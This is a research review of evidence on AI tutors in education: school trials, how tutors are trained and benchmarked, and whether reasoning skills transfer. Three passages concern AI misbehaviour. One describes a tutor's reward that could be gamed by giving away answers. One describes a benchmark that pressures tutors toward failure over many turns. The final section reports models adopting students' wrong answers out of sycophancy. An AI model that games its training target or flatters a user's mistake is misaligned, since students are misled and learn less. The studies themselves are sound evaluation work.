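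Oreopoulos and Low interpret the largest group cautiously, because a bare "48" may come from a student making as little effort as possible but is also a good reply to a tutor that has just asked for a number. The table is therefore better evidence that students rarely started a mathematical conversation than that they refused to take part in one.

Among students still in the remedial sessions, the number of conversations with Khanmigo stayed at about 2.6 a week from the autumn to the spring of the second year. Their practice time rose from 42 to 48 minutes a week, so they had fewer conversations per minute of practice. The logs therefore don't support the natural explanation, given in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026), that many students tried to extract the answer, were refused, and largely stopped using the tutor. Some students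 did behave like this. One asked for the answer because there was no point redoing a question already marked wrong.

The logs also leave out any help that students got from people. These were small groups with an adult in charge, and a student who made a mistake could have asked the adult for help or corrected a slip alone, so a mistake with no message to Khanmigo isn't always a missed chance to learn.

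### Khan's reading and the redesign

Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, welcomed the trial. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues that the key figure is 0.14 SD, the gain for students who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year. Khan writes that the researchers "isolated" those students, but Oreopoulos and Low kept everyone in the calculation and then adjusted the result. They explain that isolating those students would mislead, because students left the sessions when they caught up, so a program that works loses its most successful students. Students assigned to Khan Academy spent only about 61 per cent of their second-year terms in the sessions, and dividing the average gain of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives about 0.14. This is a reasonable estimate of what a full year of the program does, provided that students gained nothing more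 from it after they left. It is no more certain than the smaller figure, because it is the same result on a different scale, and it still doesn't separate the effect of the tutor from that of the practice.

Khan and the researchers largely agree about the tutor itself. According to the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, Khan called Khanmigo "a non-event" for many students and compared it to an adult who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that only about 15 per cent of students with access engage with it. The Tennessee students, who had a set time and a supervisor, were probably among its heavier users.

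Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo and built it into the practice page. A student who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, the tutor opens automatically and offers to work through the problem. Khan writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the aim is to make productive struggle "harder to sidestep", though students can still decline. He also told Barshay of a plan to give students credit for using the tutor after a mistake, so that a problem redone with its help would count towards their target of five correct answers.

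The Tennessee trial ended before this redesign reached the schools, but it overlapped with a smaller change. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy began opening the chat window automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent a message, whether or not they had made a mistake. So having to open the window was probably not what had kept students from using it. A tutor that responds to a particular mistake may do better than an open window, but the January result is a reason to wait for a trial before assuming so.

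### Human helpers and a reading program

If students won't start a conversation with software, a person might persuade them to. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested this in two randomized trials with a total of 355 elementary-school students, most from poor families. All the students were supposed to use an AI reading program for two 30-minute sessions a week. Some worked alone, and others worked in small groups with a helper who checked in with them, dealt with technical problems and encouraged them but didn't teach reading. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students in the other.

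Among the students working alone, 39 per cent in the first district and 47 per cent in the second never used the program. Average use in this group was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. Helpers added one minute a week in the first district and more than four in the second, although they spent about half of each session talking. Students with helpers also read 71 per cent more stories in the first district and 80 per cent more in the second, but in the first district that meant one extra story every five weeks. Reading scores didn't improve in either district, which isn't surprising, since the program's developer recommends at least 30 minutes a week. Robinson told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*) that the students never got close enough to that amount to show whether the program works.

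The trials don't show why students stayed away. Some may have found the program dull, or their teachers may have given them something else to do. Students who used it tended to be stronger readers already and were less likely to be receiving special education. So if a school buys such a program for its weakest readers, they may use it least.

### Why the Arizona gains may not come from the tutor

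Goblins, a maths practice website, seems to have done better. In the 2025–26 school year, about 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped with each step by text, on a shared whiteboard or aloud. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the end-of-year test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

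Students weren't randomly assigned to use Goblins, so this gap can't be credited to the tool. A student who solves two extra problems every week may be keener on maths than another student with the same earlier scores, and might have pulled ahead with a worksheet instead. Teachers also decided who used Goblins. The district encouraged them to give it to struggling students, but some assigned it to whole classes and others ignored it, so the heavy users may have had more organised teachers. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial. Such trials are rare. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. Only 20 gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and none of them came from American schools.

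The take-up figures are more informative. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, far more than one in twenty. Jing Liu, who led the study, thinks students liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which could also speak Spanish and six other languages. Having a teacher set the problems may have mattered just as much, as it did with ASSISTments. But two problems a week is not much. Only 6 per cent of students used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation, so by that standard it had the 5 percent problem too.

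### Liking a tool and learning from it

Students don't always prefer the way of studying that helps them most. In an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues (2026), 405 students aged 14 and 15 each studied one passage using only a chatbot and another by taking notes, either with or without the chatbot. Three days later, they understood and remembered more of the passage on which they had taken notes. Yet most preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. Many said it made difficult material easier to follow. The students in Turkey who used GPT Base also failed to notice that they had learned less. Taking notes helped even when students had the chatbot, so they could keep using the tool they liked if they did some of the work themselves.

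Students sometimes have good reason to prefer the easier tool. In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026) studied Chinese students preparing for the Zhongkao, the exam that decides which senior high school they can attend. In interviews, students objected to tutors that made them answer a series of questions before showing a solution. One student with heavy evening homework wanted to check problems she already knew how to do and move on. Feng and colleagues conclude that such students don't reject reasoning but want to decide when it is worth the time.

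Their own app, AITutor, therefore shows the answer early and lets students open the steps behind it. Twelve students used it for 12 days. One had set up a problem about a function's graph correctly, saw that her answer differed from the app's, and worked out that she had made an arithmetic slip. Checking the answer first can be a sensible way to study. Some students who jumped to the last hint in older tutoring software used it as a worked example. But the AITutor students rarely went further, opening the follow-up questions on 14 of 140 solution pages and trying a similar problem after 4 of 93 invitations. One said she could barely finish her homework as it was.

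This is weak evidence about students in general. The objections to compulsory questioning come from interviews with four students, and in the field study the app produced a solution for only 84 of 149 attempts. Feng and colleagues also didn't test what students had learned. The study is still useful because it reports the students' own reasons, which click logs can't show.

### Do students dislike the effort, or see no reason for it?

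All this may mean that most students avoid effortful help whenever they can. Kentz, an educator who has tried such tools with students for two years, reports in *Want Students to Think With AI?* (2026) that students who have a choice go to the chatbot in the next tab that gives them the answer. Kentz also admits to being bored by a tutor that asked guiding questions. If this is the full explanation, a better-designed tutor will make little difference, and schools will have to either require students to use it or do without it.

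But the Tennessee students did not avoid effort in general. Every week, in sessions they had to attend, they worked through maths problems that were hard for them. They skipped the conversation with Khanmigo, where a good explanation, unlike a correct answer to a problem, did not move them towards mastering a skill. For a student who had already got the question wrong, asking for the answer made sense. NUMI's three-in-a-row rule gave students more reason to understand their mistakes, and there the AI tutor did seem to help. This suggests that the designs gave students too little reason to want the help, which fits the evidence better than a simple dislike of effort, though the NUMI gain was small and uncertain.

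Kentz would give students a reason to use the tutor by grading the conversation itself. In a four-week project at a school in Switzerland, 21 students helped write criteria for good use of AI, such as precise questions and critical responses, and then handed in their ChatGPT transcripts to be graded. Afterwards, 18 said their approach to AI had changed. The project had no comparison group, and most of the results are self-reported, as Kentz acknowledges. Grades would certainly get students talking to the tutor, but they would also tempt students to write clever questions for the transcript, just as Khan's proposed credit could tempt them to make a mistake and click through the help.

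A reward can also produce a behaviour without making it a habit. Students who discuss their mistakes to earn credit may stop when the credit ends, although Roll and colleagues found that better help-seeking lasted at least a month after the prompts ended, within the same software. Khan Academy could test whether the habit lasts by offering the credit in a random half of its schools for a term, then withdrawing it and counting how many students still asked for help after a mistake.

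## What are AI tutors trained and tested to do?

By default, a language model answers questions. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trace this to its training, first on text in which answers usually follow questions, then on people's ratings of single replies, which favour immediate help. Asking the student a question may do more good three messages later, but those ratings don't measure later effects. To build a tutor, developers can give the model written instructions, train it further on conversations that people have rated, or train it by trial and error towards a measured target, and they often combine these methods.

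### Instructions in a prompt

The easiest method is to put instructions ahead of the conversation, such as "do not give away the answer". Developers train models to rank these *system instructions* above anything the student types. GPT Tutor in the Turkish experiment worked this way, and so did ChatGPT's study mode when OpenAI launched it in 2025. OpenAI accepted some inconsistent behaviour because it could change instructions quickly, and planned to train the behaviour into its models later. That year Anthropic opened Claude's Learning mode to all users as one of several reply styles, which are also sets of instructions.

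Instructions can greatly change how a model teaches. Macina and colleagues tested several models on TutorMoments, a benchmark in which the tutor talks to a simulated student and another model scores the conversation from 0 to 1. One score is for rigour, roughly how far the tutor presses the student to reason and justify. With a plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.31. When the prompt also stated the scoring criteria, they scored 0.92 and 0.83, which suggests that both models could press students for reasons but mostly didn't without being asked.

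Nobody can write an instruction for every situation, and students argue with the tutor. Companies that build tutors told Google they wanted a model that would follow its instructions even when a student tried to get around them.

### Training on rated conversations

Google gave a version of its Gemini model extra training for teaching and called it LearnLM. *LearnLM* (2024), by the Google team that built it, describes two stages of this training. The model first learned to imitate example conversations, each beginning with an instruction that described the teaching in it. The instructions had to be specific, because a model trained on vague ones learns to ignore them. Then people rated the model's replies by how well they followed the instruction, a second model learned to predict the ratings, and LearnLM learned to write replies that the second model would rate highly. The team found this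 rating stage much more effective than imitation.

Google has published five principles for LearnLM: encourage active learning, manage cognitive load, adapt to the learner, stimulate curiosity, and deepen *metacognition* (students' awareness of their own thinking). But the raters judged whether replies followed instructions. After consulting schools, companies and nonprofits, the team had concluded that good tutoring varies too much across ages, subjects and cultures to have a single definition, and that developers and teachers should specify what they want. The training therefore teaches LearnLM to stimulate curiosity or drill multiplication tables, depending on what it is asked to do.

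To test LearnLM, the team had experienced tutors play learners in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the transcripts. These experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the version of Gemini it was based on. All these models are now old, and Google has since built the training into Gemini. The experts' judgement is useful, but the tutors were only playing learners, so the comparison can't show which model teaches more. Ratings from real students would have another problem, since people tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

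### Training towards a number

*Reinforcement learning* does not need example conversations. The model tries many replies, a program scores the outcomes by criteria that someone has to choose, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor maths in conversations with another model that played the student. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem again several times, and its success rate counted towards the tutor's score. Other models then read the conversation and rejected it if the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful. Each rejection lowered the score by a fixed amount.

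Suppose a student succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a tutor that gives away the answer, and 60 per cent of the time with a tutor that only guides. With λ at zero, the first tutor scores 0.9 and the second 0.6. With λ at 0.5, the first tutor's score drops to 0.4, below the second's. The table shows the results of training tutors with different penalties.

| Penalty (λ) | Rise in the simulated student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
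|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Results at penalties of 1 and 1.25 don't fit this order neatly, but the general trade-off is clear. The success rates overstate what the answer-giving tutor achieved, because the simulated student faced the same problem again with the conversation still in view and could copy the answer.

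Macina and colleagues, who include Manu Kapur, the researcher behind productive failure, tried to close that loophole. Their simulated student gets a new problem of the same type and can see only its own side of the conversation, so the tutor should no longer benefit from giving away the answer. Yet a small tutor trained this way still gave away the answer in 61 per cent of conversations. The simulated student improved about as much whether or not the tutor told it the answer, so the training neither encouraged nor discouraged telling. When the researchers also penalised any conversation that contained a false statement or gave away the solution, the figure fell to 31 per cent.

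The final version of their largest tutor, Eduardo, shows how such a target can change a tutor's habits. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9 to 22 per cent of its moves, though they weren't part of the score. Explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 per cent, and praise stayed at about 2 per cent. Eduardo also stopped asking students to work on their own, though nobody had decided to discourage independence. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one, with the test straight afterwards.

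Llama, the model that played the student, doesn't get bored or give up, and what helps it may not help a fourteen-year-old. Explaining, one of the teaching methods Eduardo nearly stopped using, worked better than hints in the trial by Cao and colleagues. *PEARL* (2026) describes another approach, in which a judge model grades the whole conversation on several teaching criteria and considers what the simulated student understood at each point. This allows training to target good teaching more precisely, but the grades still depend on a model's judgment of what good teaching is.

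### What purpose-built tutors have achieved

The largest gain came from a physics course at Harvard. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, had 194 students learn one topic with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class built around discussion and problem-solving. Half the students used the tutor in the first week, and the groups swapped in the second. The instructors wrote the tutor's prompts and gave it worked solutions so it didn't have to find the answers itself. The median score on a test after the lesson was 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 with the class, and published estimates of the gain range from 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. With the tutor, students also spent less time and reported feeling more engaged and motivated.

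The study covered two lessons and tested students immediately, so the gain is weak evidence about a whole course. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the researchers would use such a tutor to introduce new material, freeing class time for advanced problem-solving and group work. Under that plan, the habits discussed in this report would still be taught mostly in class. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports gains well beyond one campus.

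Google tested LearnLM with Eedi, a British maths platform, in a trial of 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When students got a question wrong, they received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a human or LearnLM, and a human checked each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it. The checkers approved about three-quarters of these messages with little or no editing, and found five factual errors in 3,617 messages.

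On retrying the question, 93 per cent of LearnLM's students got it right, compared with 91 per cent of the human tutors' students and 65 per cent of those who got a hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66.2, 60.7 and 56.2 per cent. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* puts LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on that question between −1.4 and +12.4 points, so it may well be zero.

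Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* conclude from this trial that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The trial can't show that, because the humans often cut short questioning that LearnLM would otherwise have continued.

In Sierra Leone, Google tested Gemini's Guided Learning, the teaching mode that now includes LearnLM's training. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the education organisation Fab AI, reports on 48 maths classes in 12 junior secondary schools. Researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Among the 1,423 students who took both tests, those in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others,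 with a wide range of uncertainty from 0.03 to 0.49.

Sixty-nine per cent of students reached the target of 12 hours, which is remarkably high for educational software. The obvious reason is that the lesson plan included using Gemini in class. Another Gemini model classified about three-quarters of Gemini's messages as asking a guiding question and only 2 per cent as giving a direct solution.

But the comparison classes had their usual lessons, without tablets, partner work or the new lesson plan. Any of these might have produced part of the gain, and no class used Gemini with the teaching mode switched off. A student who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained an estimated 0.45 SD, while one who started the same distance below gained only about 0.06 SD. The researchers suspect that weak reading, little experience with computers and low motivation limited the weaker students'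 gains.

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues improved how the tutor chose the next problem, without changing the chatbot. Bailey cites this trial for productive struggle. In ten Taipei high schools, 770 students learned Python with a chatbot that held back answers until they had made a real effort. For half of them, an algorithm estimated how much each student already knew, how fast they were learning and how far they were likely to get. It updated these estimates using the student's code and the quality of their questions to the chatbot, then simulated many possible sequences of problems and assigned the next problem from the best sequence. The other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

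The average gain on the final exam was 0.15 SD, but beginners gained 0.215 SD and students who already knew some Python gained nothing. Students with the algorithm finished about as many problems as those without it, but spent about three minutes longer on each, according to The Hechinger Report. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all the gain to this extra engagement. They reject the simpler explanation, that the algorithm just set harder problems, based on a pilot study of 28 students, which is too few to settle it. Students had volunteered for the course, which could help them get into university, so less motivated students might not have put in the extra time.

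### What the benchmarks reward

Trials take months, so developers mostly compare tutors on benchmarks, which score a model's replies to prepared or simulated students. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes what the main benchmarks have in common. Tutors lose marks for stating the answer, doing a calculation for the student, explaining a full solution, or answering a question without following up. They gain marks for asking students to justify their reasoning. By that standard, the human tutors were wrong to cut LearnLM's questioning short when students had finished and wanted to leave.

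*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) treats poor teaching as a safety problem. It lists 48 risks in 11 groups, from misinformation to learned helplessness, and tests 11 models in maths, physics and chemistry. In one example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor tells the student to substitute 2 and check, while an unsafe one replies that x is 5 and shows the working.

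Every model had a harm rate above 60 per cent in at least five of the 11 groups, and larger models were not reliably safer. Hazra and colleagues use the term "pedagogical harm" for harm to the relationship between student and tutor, such as making the student dependent or too trusting. Its average rate rose from 17.7 per cent in single exchanges to 77.8 per cent in longer conversations.

The researchers built those longer conversations with a method from security testing. The simulated student starts with an honest question, then pushes the tutor, message by message, towards a particular failure. The 77.8 per cent is therefore the failure rate under deliberate pressure. Some students do push like this, but in Sierra Leone only 5 per cent of the conversation was mainly an attempt to get answers. Experiments also haven't settled whether the behaviour labelled "unsafe" harms learning, and showing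 the working straight away is close to what helped students most in Cao's trial.

Hazra and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to measuring habits, because its list of risks includes reduced curiosity and weaker self-evaluation. But it assesses the tutor's replies, so a reply expected to discourage checking counts as a harm whether or not any student checks less afterwards. None of these benchmarks measures whether, a week later and without the tutor, a student tries before asking, checks an answer unprompted, keeps going when stuck or challenges a wrong answer. A simulated student can't show this, because it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Researchers can measure such habits in people, as Roll and colleagues did a month after switching off their Help Tutor, but doing so is slow and expensive.

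### Leaving persistence out of the sum

Suppose a district tries two AI tutors for a year and tracks students' test scores and their persistence, which it measures by how long they keep trying hard problems without the tutor. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Test scores | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | +0.20 SD | −0.10 SD |
| Tutor B | +0.12 SD | +0.10 SD |

To choose, the district has to decide how much a gain in persistence is worth compared with an equal gain in scores. If this weight is *w*, tutor A is worth 0.20 − 0.10*w* and tutor B is worth 0.12 + 0.10*w*. These are equal at *w* = 0.4, so tutor A ranks first only if persistence counts for less than 0.4 times as much as scores. If persistence and scores count equally, tutor B ranks first, with 0.22 to tutor A's 0.10.

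A company that trains or chooses its tutor on scores alone will pick A. It makes the same choice as someone who thinks persistence is worth nothing (*w* = 0), even if it has no view about persistence and has never measured it. Optimizing for scores alone is therefore a choice of values. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had to make a similar choice explicitly when they set λ, although λ weights the tutor's behaviour rather than the student's habits.

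A district can have good reasons to give persistence a low weight. Persistence is hard to measure, and the district might expect only a quarter of the measured gap between the tutors to be real. The gap would then be 0.05 instead of 0.20, and tutor A would rank first for any weight up to 1.6. So a district could reasonably buy tutor A even if it cared more about persistence than scores.

Uncertainty can also favour B. Students who persist may learn more in later years, in which case even a district that cares only about scores should give persistence some weight. If one standard deviation of persistence eventually added half a standard deviation to scores, and the first year's gains lasted, B would raise scores more, by 0.17 compared with 0.15.

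## Can a tutor teach reasoning that carries over to new problems?

Districts gain little from better persistence or reasoning if students show it only while using the tutor. A tutor may get a student to ask whether x = 10 fits the original equation, but the school also wants that student to notice an impossible chemistry result or an implausible statistic in a speech. Teachers were trying to teach this long before chatbots, with mixed success.

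### Teaching critical thinking without AI

*Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami et al., 2015) pooled 341 results from studies that used standardized tests to evaluate lessons meant to improve critical thinking. On average, students who had these lessons scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than comparison students, though results varied widely. Lessons worked better when students had discussions, worked on realistic problems or had a mentor. In a 2008 review, Abrami's group found that explicitly teaching the principles of good reasoning alongside a subject had the largest effect, while courses that left students to absorb the principles from the subject matter had very little.

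This is fairly encouraging for AI tutors, since a chatbot can discuss a question with every student in a class at once. But a tutor that asks good questions and never explains what makes them good resembles the courses that achieved little. Many of the studies lacked random assignment, and a test of critical thinking can look a lot like the exercises in the course.

English trials of Philosophy for Children looked for a more distant effect, on reading and maths. In this programme, which the American philosopher Matthew Lipman began around 1970, pupils choose a question, such as whether it is ever right to lie, and discuss it as a class with the teacher's guidance. Stephen Gorard and colleagues at Durham University tested it in 48 primary schools and reported in 2015 that pupils had gained 0.12 SD in reading and 0.10 SD in maths relative to comparison schools. However, the two groups started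 at different levels, and the evaluators compared pupils' progress, which can overstate the gains of a group that starts behind. A later trial in nearly 200 schools, published in 2021, found no gain in reading or maths, although teachers thought their pupils had become better at expressing views and respecting other people's.

The second trial tested pupils on reading and maths, which are very different from a discussion about lying, so we can't tell from it whether the pupils argued better. But it does mean that a school can't count on such discussions to raise exam results.

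### Why reasoning often stays where students learned it

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) notes that transfer often requires teaching that explicitly connects the old situation with the new one. The habit of checking shows why. Willingham argues that each subject needs its own checks. A student who checks equations also may not think to check a historical document, because the two look so different. The inclination to check could still carry over, but a tutor that prompts a check after every line gives students little practice in remembering to do it.

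In 2002 the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci pointed out that a new problem can differ from familiar ones in several ways at once. It may come from another subject and also arise months later, outside school or for a different purpose. A study that changes only the numbers in a problem and tests students the same afternoon covers very little of that difference.

Reasoning can also carry over to less similar problems. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported testing American graduate students on how they applied statistics and research methods to everyday questions. One question asked why the best batting averages early in a baseball season are higher than anyone manages over a whole season. (Luck has more effect over a few games.) Over two years, psychology students' scores rose by about 70 per cent, while chemistry students' scores barely changed. The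 study didn't assign students to subjects at random, but the two groups started with similar scores. The psychology students also had two years of constant practice with messy evidence about people, much more than any tutor has offered.

Transfer is also hard to measure. If the test resembles the practice, a good score may only mean that students learned the exercise. If the test is very different, a poor score might mean that they learned nothing, that they didn't see the connection, or that they knew too little about the new subject to use what they had learned. Students taking a critical thinking test also know they are expected to think carefully, so their scores can't show whether they would do so when nobody asks them to.

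### What questioning chatbots have changed

Kao and colleagues (2025) report the most promising result in *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms*, a study of 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders. One group did science investigations in which they built an argument from their evidence, then defended and revised it with feedback from classmates. A second group did the same with feedback from ChatGPT's study mode, which questioned them about their arguments. A third group had neither. The ChatGPT group improved more than both other groups in scientific argumentation and critical thinking, and also felt more capable and more engaged. The researchers found no clear change in *self-regulation*, or how well students plan and monitor their own learning.

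With about 30 students in each group, a difference smaller than roughly half a standard deviation would probably be hard to distinguish from chance. The study could therefore have missed a modest change in self-regulation, and the gains that small studies do find tend to be overestimates. No group used ChatGPT in its ordinary setting, so the gains may have come from getting prompt, detailed feedback of any kind, with the questions adding little.

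Fütterer and colleagues (2026) did include that comparison. According to Walker and colleagues, 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 studied physics or English with a chatbot. One group used standard ChatGPT. For the other two, the chatbot added prompts about either learning strategies or why the material was useful. Neither kind of prompt clearly improved students' use of strategies, their effort, their interest or their knowledge, and the strategy prompts made the material seem less relevant to students. The prompts may have done so little because they left the teaching itself unchanged, so students could ignore the advice and still get the next explanation.

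Degen and colleagues (2025) had 65 trainee teachers in Germany spend about five minutes refining a research question with either a questioning chatbot or an ordinary one. The study measured only what the students thought of the help, and those with the questioning chatbot felt much more supported in thinking critically and independently. *AI-mediated instructional guidance* (Degen, 2026), which summarizes results from what seem to be the same participants, adds ratings of the research questions by two independent judges. The questions improved somewhat in both groups, with no detectable difference between them. As in the trial by Cao and colleagues, students' sense that a tutor makes them think is apparently a poor guide to whether their thinking has improved.

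In an experiment by Singh and colleagues (2026), which Walker and colleagues also summarise, 97 American graduate students wrote hints to help someone else find a bug in a program. Some had to write their own hint before they could see one from the AI. Their hints became better and identified the error more accurately, but these students did no better on the test afterwards than students without AI.

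### ChatGPT and a lesson in causal reasoning

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested whether students who have learned a way of reasoning still use it when ChatGPT could do the work. The participants were 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management at Bocconi University in Milan in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the students' 13 classes to a short lesson in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both, or neither, and ran the whole experiment in one class session of about 45 minutes.

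The lesson was a game with 12 two-choice questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and say when it would not. Worked examples introduced each idea, and an explanation followed every answer. Students without the lesson answered questions about the same city but got no examples or feedback.

Everyone then acted as a consultant to the university shop, which sells branded clothes and gifts mainly to current students. Few of the university's 144,000 alumni buy anything there. Students had about 180 words to recommend how to make alumni more aware of the shop and more likely to use it. Those with ChatGPT had GPT-4o, already an old model, open in another browser tab.

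Twenty master's students marked the recommendations from 1 to 5 for awareness and for usage. Three of them marked each recommendation, without knowing which group the student who wrote it was in. The average mark was 2.24 for students who had neither treatment, 2.14 for those who had the lesson, 3.07 for those who had ChatGPT and 3.04 for those who had both. The researchers also had GPT-5 score the reasoning in each text, and used software to count the ideas and measure how much they differed from other students' ideas. The table shows the change relative to students who had neither treatment, in standard deviations, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

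| Measure | Lesson only | ChatGPT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark for awareness and usage | −0.13 | +1.02 | +0.99 |
| Clear chain of cause and effect | +0.15 | +0.45 | +1.08 |
| Explains why the plan should work | +0.55 | −0.02 | +0.83 |
| Says when the plan would fail | +0.85 | +0.03 | +1.07 |
| Number of ideas | +0.11 | +0.71 | +1.04 |
| Difference from other students' ideas | +0.47 | −0.05 | +0.47 |

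ChatGPT raised the recommendations' marks and made them more like those of a marketing professor, the shop's manager and an expert alumnus. About two-fifths of the gain in marks remained after the researchers allowed for coherence, number of ideas and writing style, which suggests that the content improved as well as the presentation. But in a 2024 study by Stadler and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues summarise, 91 German university students researched a scientific topic with either ChatGPT or Google, and those who used ChatGPT found the work easier but reasoned less well in their recommendations.

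The lesson changed how students argued but didn't raise their marks. The marking scheme rewarded concrete ways to reach alumni and get them to buy, such as reunion events and gift shipping. In a 180-word answer, a sentence about when a plan would fail takes the place of another tactic. Texts with more of this reasoning tended to get lower marks than otherwise similar texts, as did texts with unusual ideas. Renda concludes in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, Bocconi's own account, that universities and companies need assessments that reward unconventional answers.

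The experiment didn't establish whether the unconventional answers were good ones. The software measured how far apart ideas were in meaning, so an irrelevant idea would count as highly original. *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham, 2025), the trial's public registration, also lists ratings of novelty, feasibility and quality among the outcomes. These ratings would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them.

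The average gain in saying when a plan would fail is also smaller than the increase of 0.85 SD suggests. It amounts to 0.87 of a point on a five-point scale, where "Results may vary" is the example of a text that scores 2. Many students without the lesson wrote nothing about limits. Some trained students probably wrote much more than a token phrase.

Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that students keep using a learned skill even when a capable tool is within reach. The Bocconi students did apply a lesson learned on city policy to selling hoodies, which is real transfer, though over a short distance. But just before the trained students started writing, the researchers told them to "Remember the skills you learned during the game." In the experiment with the garden and the marching band, telling people that the two problems were similar nearly doubled the share who solved the second. The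 Bocconi students could use a lesson from a few minutes earlier when reminded, with or without ChatGPT. It is unknown whether they would think of it unprompted or remember it the following week.

Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether students learned anything from using ChatGPT, because no student with access to it did any later work without it. The only unassisted reasoning came from the classes without ChatGPT, in the same session. OpenAI claims in a heading of *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) that AI helped students "close an expertise gap", but the experiment compared the students' texts with the experts' and never tested what the students knew. OpenAI also writes that students weren't simply handing the assignment over to ChatGPT. The paper doesn't analyze how much of the text students wrote themselves, although the researchers invited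 them to share their chat logs.

Four of the paper's twelve authors worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors, and the paper names no funder. The random assignment and blind marking make it unlikely that this affected the main result. The researchers randomized only 13 classes but calculated their margins of error as if they had 50 independent groups of students, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The effect of ChatGPT on marks is large enough that this doesn't cast doubt on it. The small loss of marks from the lesson may not be real, although it is statistically significant in the paper's table. Asirvatham and colleagues write in the abstract of the version published by CEPR, a network of economists, that neither treatment harmed any outcome.

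### Which habits have lasted, and on what tasks?

The longest-lasting habit that software is known to have taught is asking for help well, which students still did a month after the Help Tutor's support ended. The evidence on chatbots covers much shorter periods. Students in Kao's study argued better about science after working with study mode, but Walker and colleagues count this as an immediate gain. At Bocconi, students explained their reasoning more fully minutes after a lesson on doing so, but the lesson came from a game with fixed explanations, not from ChatGPT. Students tutored by LearnLM may have done slightly better than others on the first question of the next topic, but that was also maths on the same platform.

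None of these studies shows whether using a chatbot makes students more likely to check an answer, question a source or keep going with a hard problem in another subject, because nobody has run the right test. Researchers could give a random half of students a questioning tutor in science for a term, then wait a month and ask everyone to judge an argument in history, without AI or any reminder. About 350 students would give them a good chance of detecting an effect as large as Abrami's average. The effect is likely to be much smaller in another subject a month later, so they would probably need thousands, as with the Help Tutor.

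## Should a tutor disagree with students and take sides on contested questions?

Students who are learning to question sources and revise their opinions need something to disagree with, and a tutor can provide it. How the tutor should respond depends on the kind of disagreement. If a student makes an algebra mistake, the tutor should correct it. If a student thinks the tutor is wrong, the tutor should welcome the challenge and give way only if the student is right. It is much less clear what a tutor should say when a student asks whether abortion is wrong, because informed people disagree about that.

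### Does the tutor stand by a correction?

The simplest test of sycophancy is to suggest a wrong answer and see whether the model adopts it. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a student's guess. A wrong guess lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, by up to 15 percentage points, and a right guess raised it by about as much. Students who already knew the answer therefore got better help than students who didn't. The full-size GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had mentioned on only 6 per cent of questions. These models are all old now, and they had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the problem first.

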